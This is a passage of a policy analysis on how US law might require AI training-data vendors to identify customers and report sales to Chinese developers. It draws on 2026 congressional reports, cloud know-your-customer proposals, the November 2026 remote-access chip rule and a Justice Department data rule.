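
Many developers would resist this arrangement because the vendor could watch everything their unreleased model did. Cloud customers object to inspection for much the same reason. Surge's own package also shows that the trade can work when the vendor hands over the files and a server to run them. Repeat orders make the customer easier to follow over time, but once the files leave the vendor, an environment is no easier to track than ordinary text.

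### The policy reports of late 2026

By 2026 the argument in Washington had moved from secret AI development to open sales to China. The CASE report, published in October, focused on those sales. Christensen (2026), in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, summarised it as a warning that they endanger national security and American technological leadership. That warning could support a reporting duty, a licence, a ban or a condition on government contracts, and Christensen does not link it to any one of them. The article's subject labels include federal contractors and technology exports, which a contract condition or an export licence would involve, but the labels are weak evidence of what CASE wants the government to do.

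Someone could accept the warning and still prefer that the sales continue under supervision. When a Chinese developer orders from an American vendor, it reveals which skills it wants its models to learn, as Tencent did when it requested data on finance and cybersecurity. If the orders went to a vendor elsewhere, American officials would lose the chance to see them.

The other document is *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published on November 20, 2026. It deals mainly with American companies that use Chinese models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (PRC is the People's Republic of China).

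This finding covers both extraction and data sales, which are very different conduct. In extraction, a developer collects answers in bulk from another company's model and trains its own model on them. The committees' chairmen write that major Chinese developers have done this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so the American company is the victim, whereas a data vendor sells willingly. Better identity checks might help in both cases, but a penalty for fraudulent accounts would not affect a legal sale that both sides agreed to.

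The committees group their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. No heading mentions data vendors or commits the committees to a reporting duty, licence, ban or contract condition for them. The investigation also focused on other kinds of company. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models, and none is a training-data vendor. The third finding takes up about two of the report's roughly fifty pages.

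An example in the report shows why the end user of training data can be hard to name. The report says that a model from Zhipu, a company on the Entity List, can build complete cyberattack programs without human help. Zhipu has published the model's weights, and the chairmen write that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove its safeguards. A vendor selling tasks to Zhipu could truthfully name Zhipu as the end user, although the skills learned from those tasks would soon be available to everyone. Under Egan and Heim's criteria, a large sale to Zhipu would be reported to the Commerce Department because of the buyer's name alone.

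The best objection to the third finding builds on the first half of that finding. If Chinese developers can already take what they need from American models through false accounts, stopping the vendors' sales may mostly encourage them to do more of it. This objection is plausible but unproven, because it is uncertain how far answers harvested from models can replace environments and expert graders.

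### Objections to the four instruments

Other writers and politicians have proposed more specific government measures, each with a serious drawback. Egan and Heim favour reporting, as do Hausenloy and colleagues, but it risks filling a government database with the names of famous companies while the buyers the government most needs to identify use intermediaries. United States banking law makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report. A law on data vendors could similarly criminalise split orders and false declarations, though prosecutors would still have to find them.

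Licensing would require officials to judge a dataset before anyone has trained on it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest licences and background checks for access to dangerous datasets, which could work for material on building weapons. Licensing would be much harder to apply to the products that agents mostly learn from. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may not trace back to particular training examples, and training on Surge's customer-support tasks made GLM 4.6 better at using unrelated software. An official reading the specification in the sample order would see office work and have little basis for approving or refusing it.

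Dagher's ban on direct sales to listed Chinese developers would build on existing restrictions on selling Americans' personal data. The main argument against it comes from Egan and Heim, who wrote about cloud computing in 2023, when members of Congress proposed to forbid Chinese access altogether. They expected American providers to lose business under a blanket ban while China concentrated on its own capacity or found other suppliers. The argument is weaker for data because a vendor, unlike a cloud provider, cannot cut off a Chinese customer's access to what it has already supplied. Dagher concedes that some data will reach China despite any ban, but points out that smugglers also get chips through and nobody concludes that the best chips should be sold freely.

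McCaul's condition on government contracts would be the simplest to introduce, since the government can choose its own suppliers. 观察者网 describes it as forcing companies to choose between Chinese customers and American contracts. A vendor with large Chinese sales, such as AfterQuery, might choose its Chinese customers. The Pentagon would then be unable to hire that vendor, and the Chinese developers could still buy from it.

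## Rule texts: customer checks for cloud computing

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 is the most detailed American draft of a know-your-customer duty for computing power. It would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report the largest AI training runs. In November 2026 the department instead introduced an export rule that requires data centres abroad to look into who owns their customers.

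### The January 2024 proposal

Two executive orders led to the 2024 proposal. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

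Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. This is why the proposal applies almost entirely to foreign customers.

The duty would apply to companies that offer infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose, including as a free trial. The definition covers Amazon and Microsoft as well as a small firm that rents out a few dozen servers.

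Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. When someone opened an account, the provider would establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners were all American. If they were, the check would mostly end there. For anyone else, the provider would collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses the customer used to access the account.

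The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or another method, such as a commercial database. It would decide in advance what to do if verification failed, such as refusing or limiting the account. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

Providers would certify to the Commerce Department every year that they had such a programme, but would not routinely hand over customers' names. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for data vendors would go further by giving the government the identity of every buyer above the threshold. A cloud provider could be exempted from the identification rules if it ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of its servers.

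The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. That definition suits a shell company with one owner, but it works badly for the sample order, in which a large AI developer owns the holding company that owns the buyer. If thousands of shareholders own the developer, perhaps no individual owns 25 percent. The buyer could truthfully name a director as the person in control, and the developer might never appear on the form. A rule for data vendors would have to require buyers to name parent companies as well as individuals.

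### The report on AI training

A provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's purchase resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The examples of such help included finding software vulnerabilities and automating fraudulent messages.

The department was to set and update the technical conditions. Until then, under the provisional test in Biden's order, training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and run on a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, made up of closely linked machines in one data centre.

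An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip when the department made the proposal, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. The threshold therefore amounts to

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

at full speed. Chips in a real training run might manage 40 percent of that speed, which raises the figure to about 70 million hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Even the higher estimate for training on the sample order, $24 million, is far below that.

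The provider would have 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned what the transaction was for. If a customer rented servers for ordinary work and later changed the arrangement so that it could train a model on them, that change would also start the 15-day period.

The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model from theft. No item dealt specifically with the training data or its suppliers. An official reading the report would learn how big the model would be, but little about its intended use.

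### Resellers and special measures

Many foreign customers buy American computing power from a local reseller, and the American provider may never deal with them. The proposal would make the provider responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own identification programme, which the provider would have to produce within ten days of a request from the Commerce Department. If a reseller neglected its checks, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. Resellers would also pass reports of large training runs to the provider, which would get extra time to file them.

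This arrangement lets the department reach foreign companies without prosecuting them abroad, because the American provider can cut off their service. A data vendor has less power over a reseller. Refusing to supply new tasks would hurt a reseller whose customers want new material every month, but not one that planned only a single purchase for a hidden buyer.

The proposal also includes "special measures", similar to the US Treasury's powers over foreign banks. If the Commerce Department found that a foreign customer had a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks, or that a country had many such customers or resellers, it could bar providers from opening or keeping accounts for that customer or for customers in that country, or attach conditions to those accounts. A measure would last up to a year unless the department renewed it. Ordinary customers would face only the identity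 check.

### Objections and the rule's status

Cloud companies, hosting firms and their trade associations objected in the public comments. Many thought the identity checks would burden millions of honest customers without stopping hackers, who can use stolen identities or break into an honest customer's account. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States with looser checks. Some pointed out that collecting and keeping so much personal information could conflict with European privacy law.

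Data vendors could spend more on each check than cloud providers and still pay less in total, because they have fewer customers. A cloud provider that spends $2 on checking each of a million foreign accounts pays $2 million. A data vendor with 50 customers could spend $2,000 on each, enough for a lawyer to trace a chain of owners, and pay $100,000. Stolen identities are also less of a problem, since few vendors would sign a $12 million contract with a customer they had never spoken to. The objection about foreign competitors applies just as strongly to data vendors.

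Another complaint about the AI report was that providers often can't tell what their customers are computing. Providers might report every large foreign customer or nobody at all, depending on how cautiously they read the words "could result in".

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI report, on January 20, 2025. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity checks under it, but it would need a new order or some other legal basis for the AI report.

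### The gap in export law

The 2024 proposal never closed the gap in export controls that Egan and Heim had described, which lets a Chinese company rent a chip that it may not buy. The gap exists because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods with possible military uses, control items (goods, software and technology) that move from one country or owner to another. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip changes neither country nor owner.

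The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that administers US export regulations. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that the regulations do not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an "export", as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

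Sales of training data are easiest to supervise when the vendor keeps the environments on its own servers. But under BIS's traditional view, a Chinese developer whose model connected to those servers might not be receiving an export. Sending the developer all the files is much closer to what export law has always covered, but the vendor can then no longer monitor how they are used.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would extend export controls to foreign persons who access an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, including the internet. It would give BIS clear power to regulate such access, but BIS would still have to decide which customers and uses needed a licence.

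The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee. The committee already had a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), introduced in December by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

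Despite support from both parties, the bills have moved slowly in the Senate. The bill tracker wtfvote.us, on its page *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the companion bill's latest action as its referral to committee on December 17, 2025, and Congress Docket lists nothing for the House bill after January 13, 2026. Neither bill seems to have become law by mid-November, when Wiley wrote that a new rule had narrowed BIS's old position and mentioned no new statute in its background account. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

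### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not wait for the Senate to act. On November 16, 2026, it released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the official term. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.

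The rule gets around the old opinions by regulating chip exports instead of rentals of computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will give certain companies access to a significant amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

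The rule depends on a shipment, so it seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. Delivering a chip from one American address to another is not an export, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent computing power in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover it.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of binary digits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-digit numbers, this gives

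989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million divided by 15,800 is about 760 chips. With newer and faster chips, a data centre would reach the threshold with fewer.

This is far lower than the threshold in the 2024 proposal. At full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new threshold also measures capacity rather than the size of a single project. The sample order might need $3 million of computing, which at $2 an hour per chip would occupy 760 H100s for about 80 days. A Chinese developer that wanted to finish in a month would have to rent more chips than that, and its data centre would need a licence. If it could wait six months, it could stay well under the threshold.

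The duty continues after the chips arrive. A data centre might buy them for European customers and later begin supplying a Chinese customer. If that takes the data centre over the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027.

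US export rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American components, but the new rule has no such exemption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the control still applies to American chips after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign-made machine. Regulators writing a rule on training data would similarly have to decide whether it covers a foreign reseller's dataset that includes a few hundred American tasks.

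### What a data centre must find out

The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters. This includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

A data centre operator therefore has to check who owns its customer and who will use the chips. Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s. The operator has to find out where the company is really headquartered and trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. Because the rule covers indirect access, the operator also has to ask whether the company will use the chips itself or rent them to someone else. If the ultimate parent or the end user is a Chinese developer, the operator needs a licence, because 1,000 chips exceed the threshold.

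The inquiry is wider than the licence requirement. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of the Singapore company, the operator should find that out, but a minority stake doesn't by itself make the investor the ultimate parent. The operator would then have to judge whether the investor actually controlled the company.

The operator must sometimes ask about purpose as well. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Yet the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a company such as ByteDance does both. An operator that uses the exemption therefore relies on the customer to stick to its stated use, much as a data vendor would rely on the stated end use of its tasks.

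Most of this investigation stays in the operator's files or goes into a licence application. The routine reports mentioned in the rule's summary belong to a different part of the rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, provided the shipments are reported. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

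As a result, sales to the most trusted buyers produce a steady flow of reports, while other buyers have to wait for permission. Combining reporting with permission might suit data vendors better than either alone. Sales to OpenAI or Google DeepMind could go ahead at once with a short report afterwards, and only buyers with an unclear or listed parent would have to wait. It would also generate many reports on companies that nobody suspects.

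### First criticisms

Some of the early criticism concerned how the government made the rule. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's publication that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. The complaint has some practical importance because BIS staff will have to answer operators' questions about wording that other people chose.

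The government also skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, less than a month before existing data centres need their licences. Operators will have to start applying before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers object that the rule's text makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators had reason to think those services were lawful, given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. If BIS now decides that some of the earlier deployments broke the rules, companies that followed its published advice could face penalties. A new rule for data vendors could avoid this problem by expressly excluding past sales. Several vendors have sold to Chinese developers when no rule forbade it, and they would be more willing to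 disclose their records if doing so carried no risk.

Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over how to add up computing power across several sites. BIS counts "linked data centres" together when their networks let them share work and operate as a single whole. This is meant to stop an operator from splitting 1,500 chips between two buildings and treating each as a small site. But large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so it may be hard to tell where one linked group ends. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A company could do this to comply in good faith or to stay under 12 million units at each of several sites.

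Others criticized the rule, but John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed it as an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). His statement concerned chips and did not mention training data.

The rule also removed a control closer to the data vendors' trade. It formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, this deleted the export category for AI model weights. An official who wanted to control the tasks that shape a model's weights would now have to explain why those tasks need a control when the finished weights do not.

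### Identity, size and false statements

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule differ most in whose identity matters. Under the proposal, a French hospital and a Chinese AI developer would go through the same check because both are foreign. The 2026 rule focuses on companies from listed countries, including their subsidiaries elsewhere, and traces ownership up to the ultimate parent. (The separate BIS Affiliates Rule was written to cover companies at least half owned by listed companies.) The 2026 approach is the better model for keeping American data from Chinese developers because it would identify the parent in the sample order without applying to the French hospital.

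Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule would do much to find undeclared development of autonomous agents. If an American company with American owners trained such agents in secret, the 2024 proposal would require its cloud provider only to confirm that the customer was American, and the 2026 rule would treat the company as a trusted buyer. Egan and Heim's scheme would have checked every large customer, whatever its nationality. The emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal would be a poor basis for a data rule meant to find undeclared development.

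The two texts also set different size thresholds. The proposal had no minimum for identity checks and a very high one for AI reports, which would have produced millions of checks and perhaps a handful of reports. The 2026 rule has one moderate threshold, based on how much computing power a data centre makes available. The treatment of linked data centres could carry over to training data. An authority could add together all the tasks bought by companies under the same parent, even if they used different vendors.

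When a customer lies, the seller's liability depends on what it should have noticed. Export law defines "knowledge" to include an awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate failure to look. Under BIS's long-standing "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter may normally accept what a customer tells it unless there are red flags. The demand for robust due diligence makes relying on the customer's word a weaker defence. A data centre operator that accepts a one-line statement from a new Singapore company that has no staff and is ordering 1,000 chips will find it hard to claim that it was deceived.

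Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that had no identification programme, or failed to follow its own, could face heavy civil fines, and deliberate violators could go to prison. A provider that made reasonable checks but missed a good forgery would have a much stronger defence. This standard gives companies a reason to keep careful records, but it can also encourage them to collect documents without thinking about what they show.

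Under the 2026 rule, the exporter is responsible for what it knew when it shipped the chips, and the data centre is responsible for later changes in their use. The same division would be fair to data vendors, which usually can't see what happens after delivery. It would work for a buyer in California but would be hard to enforce against one in Shenzhen. If the Shenzhen buyer had made a false statement, it would already have the files, and the main threat left would be to put it on the Entity List, which already includes some of the most likely buyers.

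## Drafting by analogy: what a vendor's report would contain

The cloud rules contain tests for identifying a customer and its owners, but almost nothing for describing data. The fullest American list of items for describing data is in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The rule, which took effect in April 2025, is meant to keep Americans' genomes, medical records, phone locations and similar personal data away from China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern".

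The rule bans bulk sales of this data to buyers from those countries. An American company may still give a supplier, employee or investor from those countries access to the data if it takes certain security measures and keeps records for ten years. The records cover the type and volume of data, the parties and their direct and indirect owners, the end use, the method of transfer, the dates and the contracts. A company officer certifies them every year, and an independent auditor examines them.

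The sample order would fall outside the rule if its simulated offices contained only fictional people, like the customers in Surge's computer shop. One section of the rule, the Department of Justice's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), does give an example involving AI training, in which an American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' personal data and the chatbot can then disclose it. The harm in that example comes from what the data reveals about people. A report on environments needs some different items because it has to describe what the data teaches a model.

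### A model form

The form below is an illustration that combines the Justice Department's items with terms that vendors already put in their contracts. No agency or policy paper has proposed it. The sample order leaves some of those terms open, and entries marked "invented" fill the gaps.

| Field | Entry for the sample order | What the vendor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, registration number and address of the company that signs | Knows it; can check it against a company register |
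| Beneficial owner | A holding company, which an AI developer owns | Must ask; can check the answer only where registers are open |
| End user | The developer's model-training team (invented) | Must ask; cannot verify after delivery |
| Product type | Copies of office programs, expert tasks and graders | Knows it |
| Number | 500 environments and 10,000 tasks | Knows it |
| Skills and task length | Spreadsheets, email and scheduling; one to four hours' work for a skilled person (invented) | Knows it |
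| Exclusivity | Not exclusive (invented) | Knows it |
| Price | $12 million | Knows it |
| Delivery and updates | Files in three batches over six months, with harder tasks on request (invented) | Knows it |
| Declared end use | Training an office assistant for the customer's own staff (invented) | Must ask; can compare it with the order but cannot verify it |
| Resale terms | No transfer outside the corporate group (invented) | Knows the terms; cannot verify that the customer keeps to them |

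The vendor could fill in eight of the eleven lines from its own contract and specification. It would have to ask the customer for the other three, which are the beneficial owner, the end user and the declared use. A law meant to keep data from barred buyers depends mostly on those three answers.

Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that companies report how they filter their datasets. This is useful for text collected from the internet, which can contain dangerous documents that no one has noticed. It would add little to a vendor's report, because a vendor that commissions every task already knows what the tasks contain.

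For the beneficial owner, the Department of Justice has a test that works well on chains of companies. A foreign company is a "covered person" if owners from the listed countries together hold at least half of it, directly or through other companies. In one of the department's examples, a resident of China owns half of company A, which wholly owns companies B and C. B holds 20 percent of company D, and C holds 30 percent. Company A therefore indirectly owns

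20% + 30% = 50%

of D, which makes D a covered person even though neither of its direct owners has a majority.

The test would still miss some buyers of training data. A 49 percent stake falls outside it, even if the owner runs the company. A company organised solely under American law also counts as American, whoever owns it, unless the attorney general designates it individually. The sample buyer would therefore normally pass if it were a Delaware company with a Chinese parent. The November 2026 chip rule instead depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explains. If the vendor lists every owner in the chain on the reporting form, with its percentage and headquarters, officials can apply whichever test they need.

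"Environment" can mean either a separately built program or a set of files, so the form should have a space for the number of each. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to finish the task, which gives officials some idea of how long the customer wants its model to work unaided.

The form should record whether the tasks are exclusive, because an official who saw only the price could badly misjudge the size of the purchase. If exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones, $12 million buys only as many exclusive tasks as $2.4 million to $3 million would buy on a shared basis.

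The delivery line should cover environments that stay on the vendor's servers. Export law leaves a gap for remote use, which the Department of Justice avoided by defining "access" to include reading or copying data through a cloud platform. A training-data law with a similar definition would apply whether the vendor sent the files or let the customer's model connect to them.

The Department of Justice's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern* (2025) contains a resale clause that a training-data vendor could use. An American company that sells bulk personal data to a foreign buyer, such as a European business, must make the buyer promise not to resell it to the listed countries. If the company learns of or suspects a breach, it must report it within 14 days. A training-data vendor would seldom learn that a customer had broken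 such a promise. Its best chance of finding out might be to discover a marked copy of its environment that someone else holds.

The report could also include how often the customer's model already succeeds at the tasks, which would be more informative to officials than most of the other lines. Vendors often know this rate from setting the tasks' difficulty. It would show how capable an unreleased model was, and customers would probably resist disclosing it more than anything else on the form.

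### A declared use and the evidence for it

Suppose two companies order the same copy of an email and calendar program, with the same 1,000 tasks. One is building a tool that books appointments for dental practices, and the other a general agent. Both could say the data will train a scheduling assistant, and the vendor could not tell from the files alone which one was lying.

The rest of the order can help show what the customer is building. A company building the dental tool needs the few programs that dental practices use, short tasks, and perhaps an occasional update. The developer of a general agent wants many unrelated programs, tasks that take hours, and harder versions as soon as its model can complete the old ones. In the sample order, the customer says it wants an assistant for its own staff but asks for copies of 500 programs, far more than most offices use. The vendor can notice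 this before delivery and ask for an explanation.

This evidence is more useful for exposing false statements than for confirming true ones. An order for 500 programs makes a narrow purpose hard to believe, but an order for five doesn't rule out a general agent, because the customer may be buying other programs elsewhere. Even an honest customer may end up with a more general model than it planned, since skills can carry over to other software, as GLM 4.6's did.

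Officials should therefore give more weight to the vendor's description of the goods than to the customer's stated purpose when judging what a model will learn. The customer's statement is more useful for establishing who will use the data and where, since the vendor has little other evidence about either. Officials can also follow up on that statement, for example by asking what changed if a company declares a dental tool and announces a general agent six months later.

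An end-use statement works only if it is specific, since "improving our models" would be true of nearly every order. The vendor could have the customer choose on a form among a product for one trade, an internal tool, a general-purpose model, testing only, and resale, and then describe the project in a sentence or two. The customer would have to renew the statement with each update, because developers reuse old environments for new models.

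### Three orders below the threshold

Suppose a law requires a full report when a customer spends at least $5 million with one vendor in a year. The sample order would produce a report if it went to a single vendor. But the buyer could place three orders with three vendors and get the same amount of material:

$4 million + $4 million + $4 million = $12 million

Each vendor would correctly conclude that its sale was below $5 million, so none would file a report, and none would have broken the law.

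The Department of Justice adds up purchases over the preceding 12 months to decide whether a sale of personal data counts as "bulk", but only purchases between the same American company and the same foreign party. Applied to training data, this method would catch three $4 million instalments from one vendor but not three orders from three vendors. BIS's method of combining linked data centres doesn't solve this problem either, because the centres' operators can find out how much computing they supply together, while competing data vendors don't know each other's sales.

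A law could make the customer declare what it has bought from other vendors. This would cost very little, but a customer that had split its order to avoid a report would probably leave those purchases out.

A safer rule would have each vendor send an authority a brief notice of every customer that spends $500,000 or more with it in a year, giving the price and the customer's ultimate parent. The authority would add up the amounts for each parent and demand full reports once the total reached $5 million. In the example, the second order would bring the total to $8 million, perhaps before the third vendor had delivered anything. To stay below $500,000 with every vendor, the buyer would have to divide its $12 million among at least 25 vendors and then get their environments and graders to work together.

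The disadvantage is that vendors would file many notices. Contracts of six or seven figures a quarter are common in the trade, so a large share of ordinary customers would reach the lower limit. A notice with two or three entries takes little work, but the authority would end up with a list of most of the industry's customers.

Adding up the purchases correctly also depends on each company naming its true parent. If the buyer used three companies and gave a different false owner for each, the authority would see three unrelated customers spending $4 million apiece.

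### What should trigger a report

Spending is the easiest trigger to apply because the vendor already has the invoices, but it is a poor guide to danger. At $2,000 each, 500 tasks on breaking into computer networks would cost $1 million, below a $5 million threshold. A $30 million order from OpenAI for spreadsheet exercises would have to be reported, though officials would learn little from it that they could not have guessed.

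A trigger based on the type of task would cover the network order whatever its price. Lawmakers would need to write and maintain a list of sensitive subjects, such as network intrusion and laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Vendors and buyers might also give borderline tasks harmless names, since much of what an intruder does resembles ordinary system administration. The sample order contains only office work, so no sensible list would cover it, although 10,000 such tasks could help a lot in building a general agent.

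If the type of customer triggers the report, the vendor would have to report the sample order only if it found the customer's parent company and that parent was on a list. It wouldn't have to report OpenAI's order. The law would also have to cover customers whose owners the vendor can't identify, since otherwise hiding the parent would be the simplest way to avoid a report. This trigger suits a law against sales to barred buyers, but it wouldn't reveal an American company secretly developing agents under its own name.

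Reporting based on suspicion can catch cases that no list anticipates, such as the customer with 500 programs and a modest stated purpose. But it relies on the vendor's judgement, and a vendor with a $12 million sale at stake has a reason not to look too closely. The Department of Justice deals with part of this problem by requiring American companies that refuse a banned sale of personal data to report, within 14 days, the would-be buyer, the data it wanted and the date. Without a similar duty for training data, a customer that refused to name its owner to one vendor could try the next.

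The department also combines several triggers in one rule. For a sale to count, the buyer must be a covered person or come from a listed country, the data must be of a listed type, and the amount must reach a limit that depends on how sensitive that type is. The limit is data on more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for identifiers such as names linked to Social Security numbers. (Data related to the US government counts in any amount.)

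A sliding scale like this would suit training data better than a single limit. A law might require a report at 100 tasks for network intrusion and at 5,000 for office software, which would cover both the $1 million order and the sample order. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as the department's are, and a buyer could still split an order among vendors unless someone added up the tasks. A sliding scale combined with the short notices looks like the best option for finding undeclared development. A rule meant to keep data from barred buyers should instead depend on who owns the customer and have no minimum order size, since a buyer can copy even a small order without limit.

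### Existing duties to disclose training data

California and the European Union already require AI developers to publish information about their training data. Like the Justice Department's rule, these laws were written for other purposes, mainly to protect privacy and copyright and to inform consumers.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Does the report name data vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department rule | American companies whose dealings give foreign parties access to sensitive personal data | The department, mostly on demand | Yes, when the vendor is the company reporting |
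| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use | The public, on the developer's website | Not necessarily; it gives the "sources or owners" of datasets |
| EU training summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | The public, on the provider's website and alongside the model | Only if the vendor's dataset is already publicly known |

The Department of Justice requires companies to keep extensive records, but few have to send it regular reports. The annual report applies only to American companies that are at least 25 percent owned by covered persons or listed countries and that have restricted dealings involving cloud computing. Neither this report nor the one on refused sales includes the end use as a standard item. Officials who want to know the end use generally have to demand the records, which they can require a company to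 provide under oath at any time.

Data vendors could have a similar duty to complete the model form for each sale, keep it for ten years and hand it over on request. This would reduce the amount of confidential information held in a government database. Such systems are usually weak because officials must already know whom to ask, but that is less of a problem in such a concentrated market. A yearly request to the four largest vendors would cover much of the trade, though it would come too late to stop a delivery.

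California's law requires a developer to post a twelve-item summary of its training data before it releases a generative AI system to the public or substantially modifies one. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*), the items include how the datasets serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer first used them, and whether it bought or licensed them. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it used synthetic data.

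A law on vendors could borrow the original act's definition of "train", which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) records as including testing, validating or fine-tuning a system. A customer could not then avoid the law by saying that it had bought the environments only for testing. Other parts of the act would help a secretive buyer. The act applies only to systems for public use, so a company that used its agent only internally would not have to post anything. And a developer that had bought all the rights to a dataset could perhaps name itself as the owner and leave the vendor out.

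The first summaries under the law were brief. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. OpenAI referred generally to "data that we partner with third parties to access" and to information from human trainers. Google posted a short statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the summaries was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. This is partly because legislators changed the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" after companies objected that it threatened trade secrets. xAI has since taken that objection to court.

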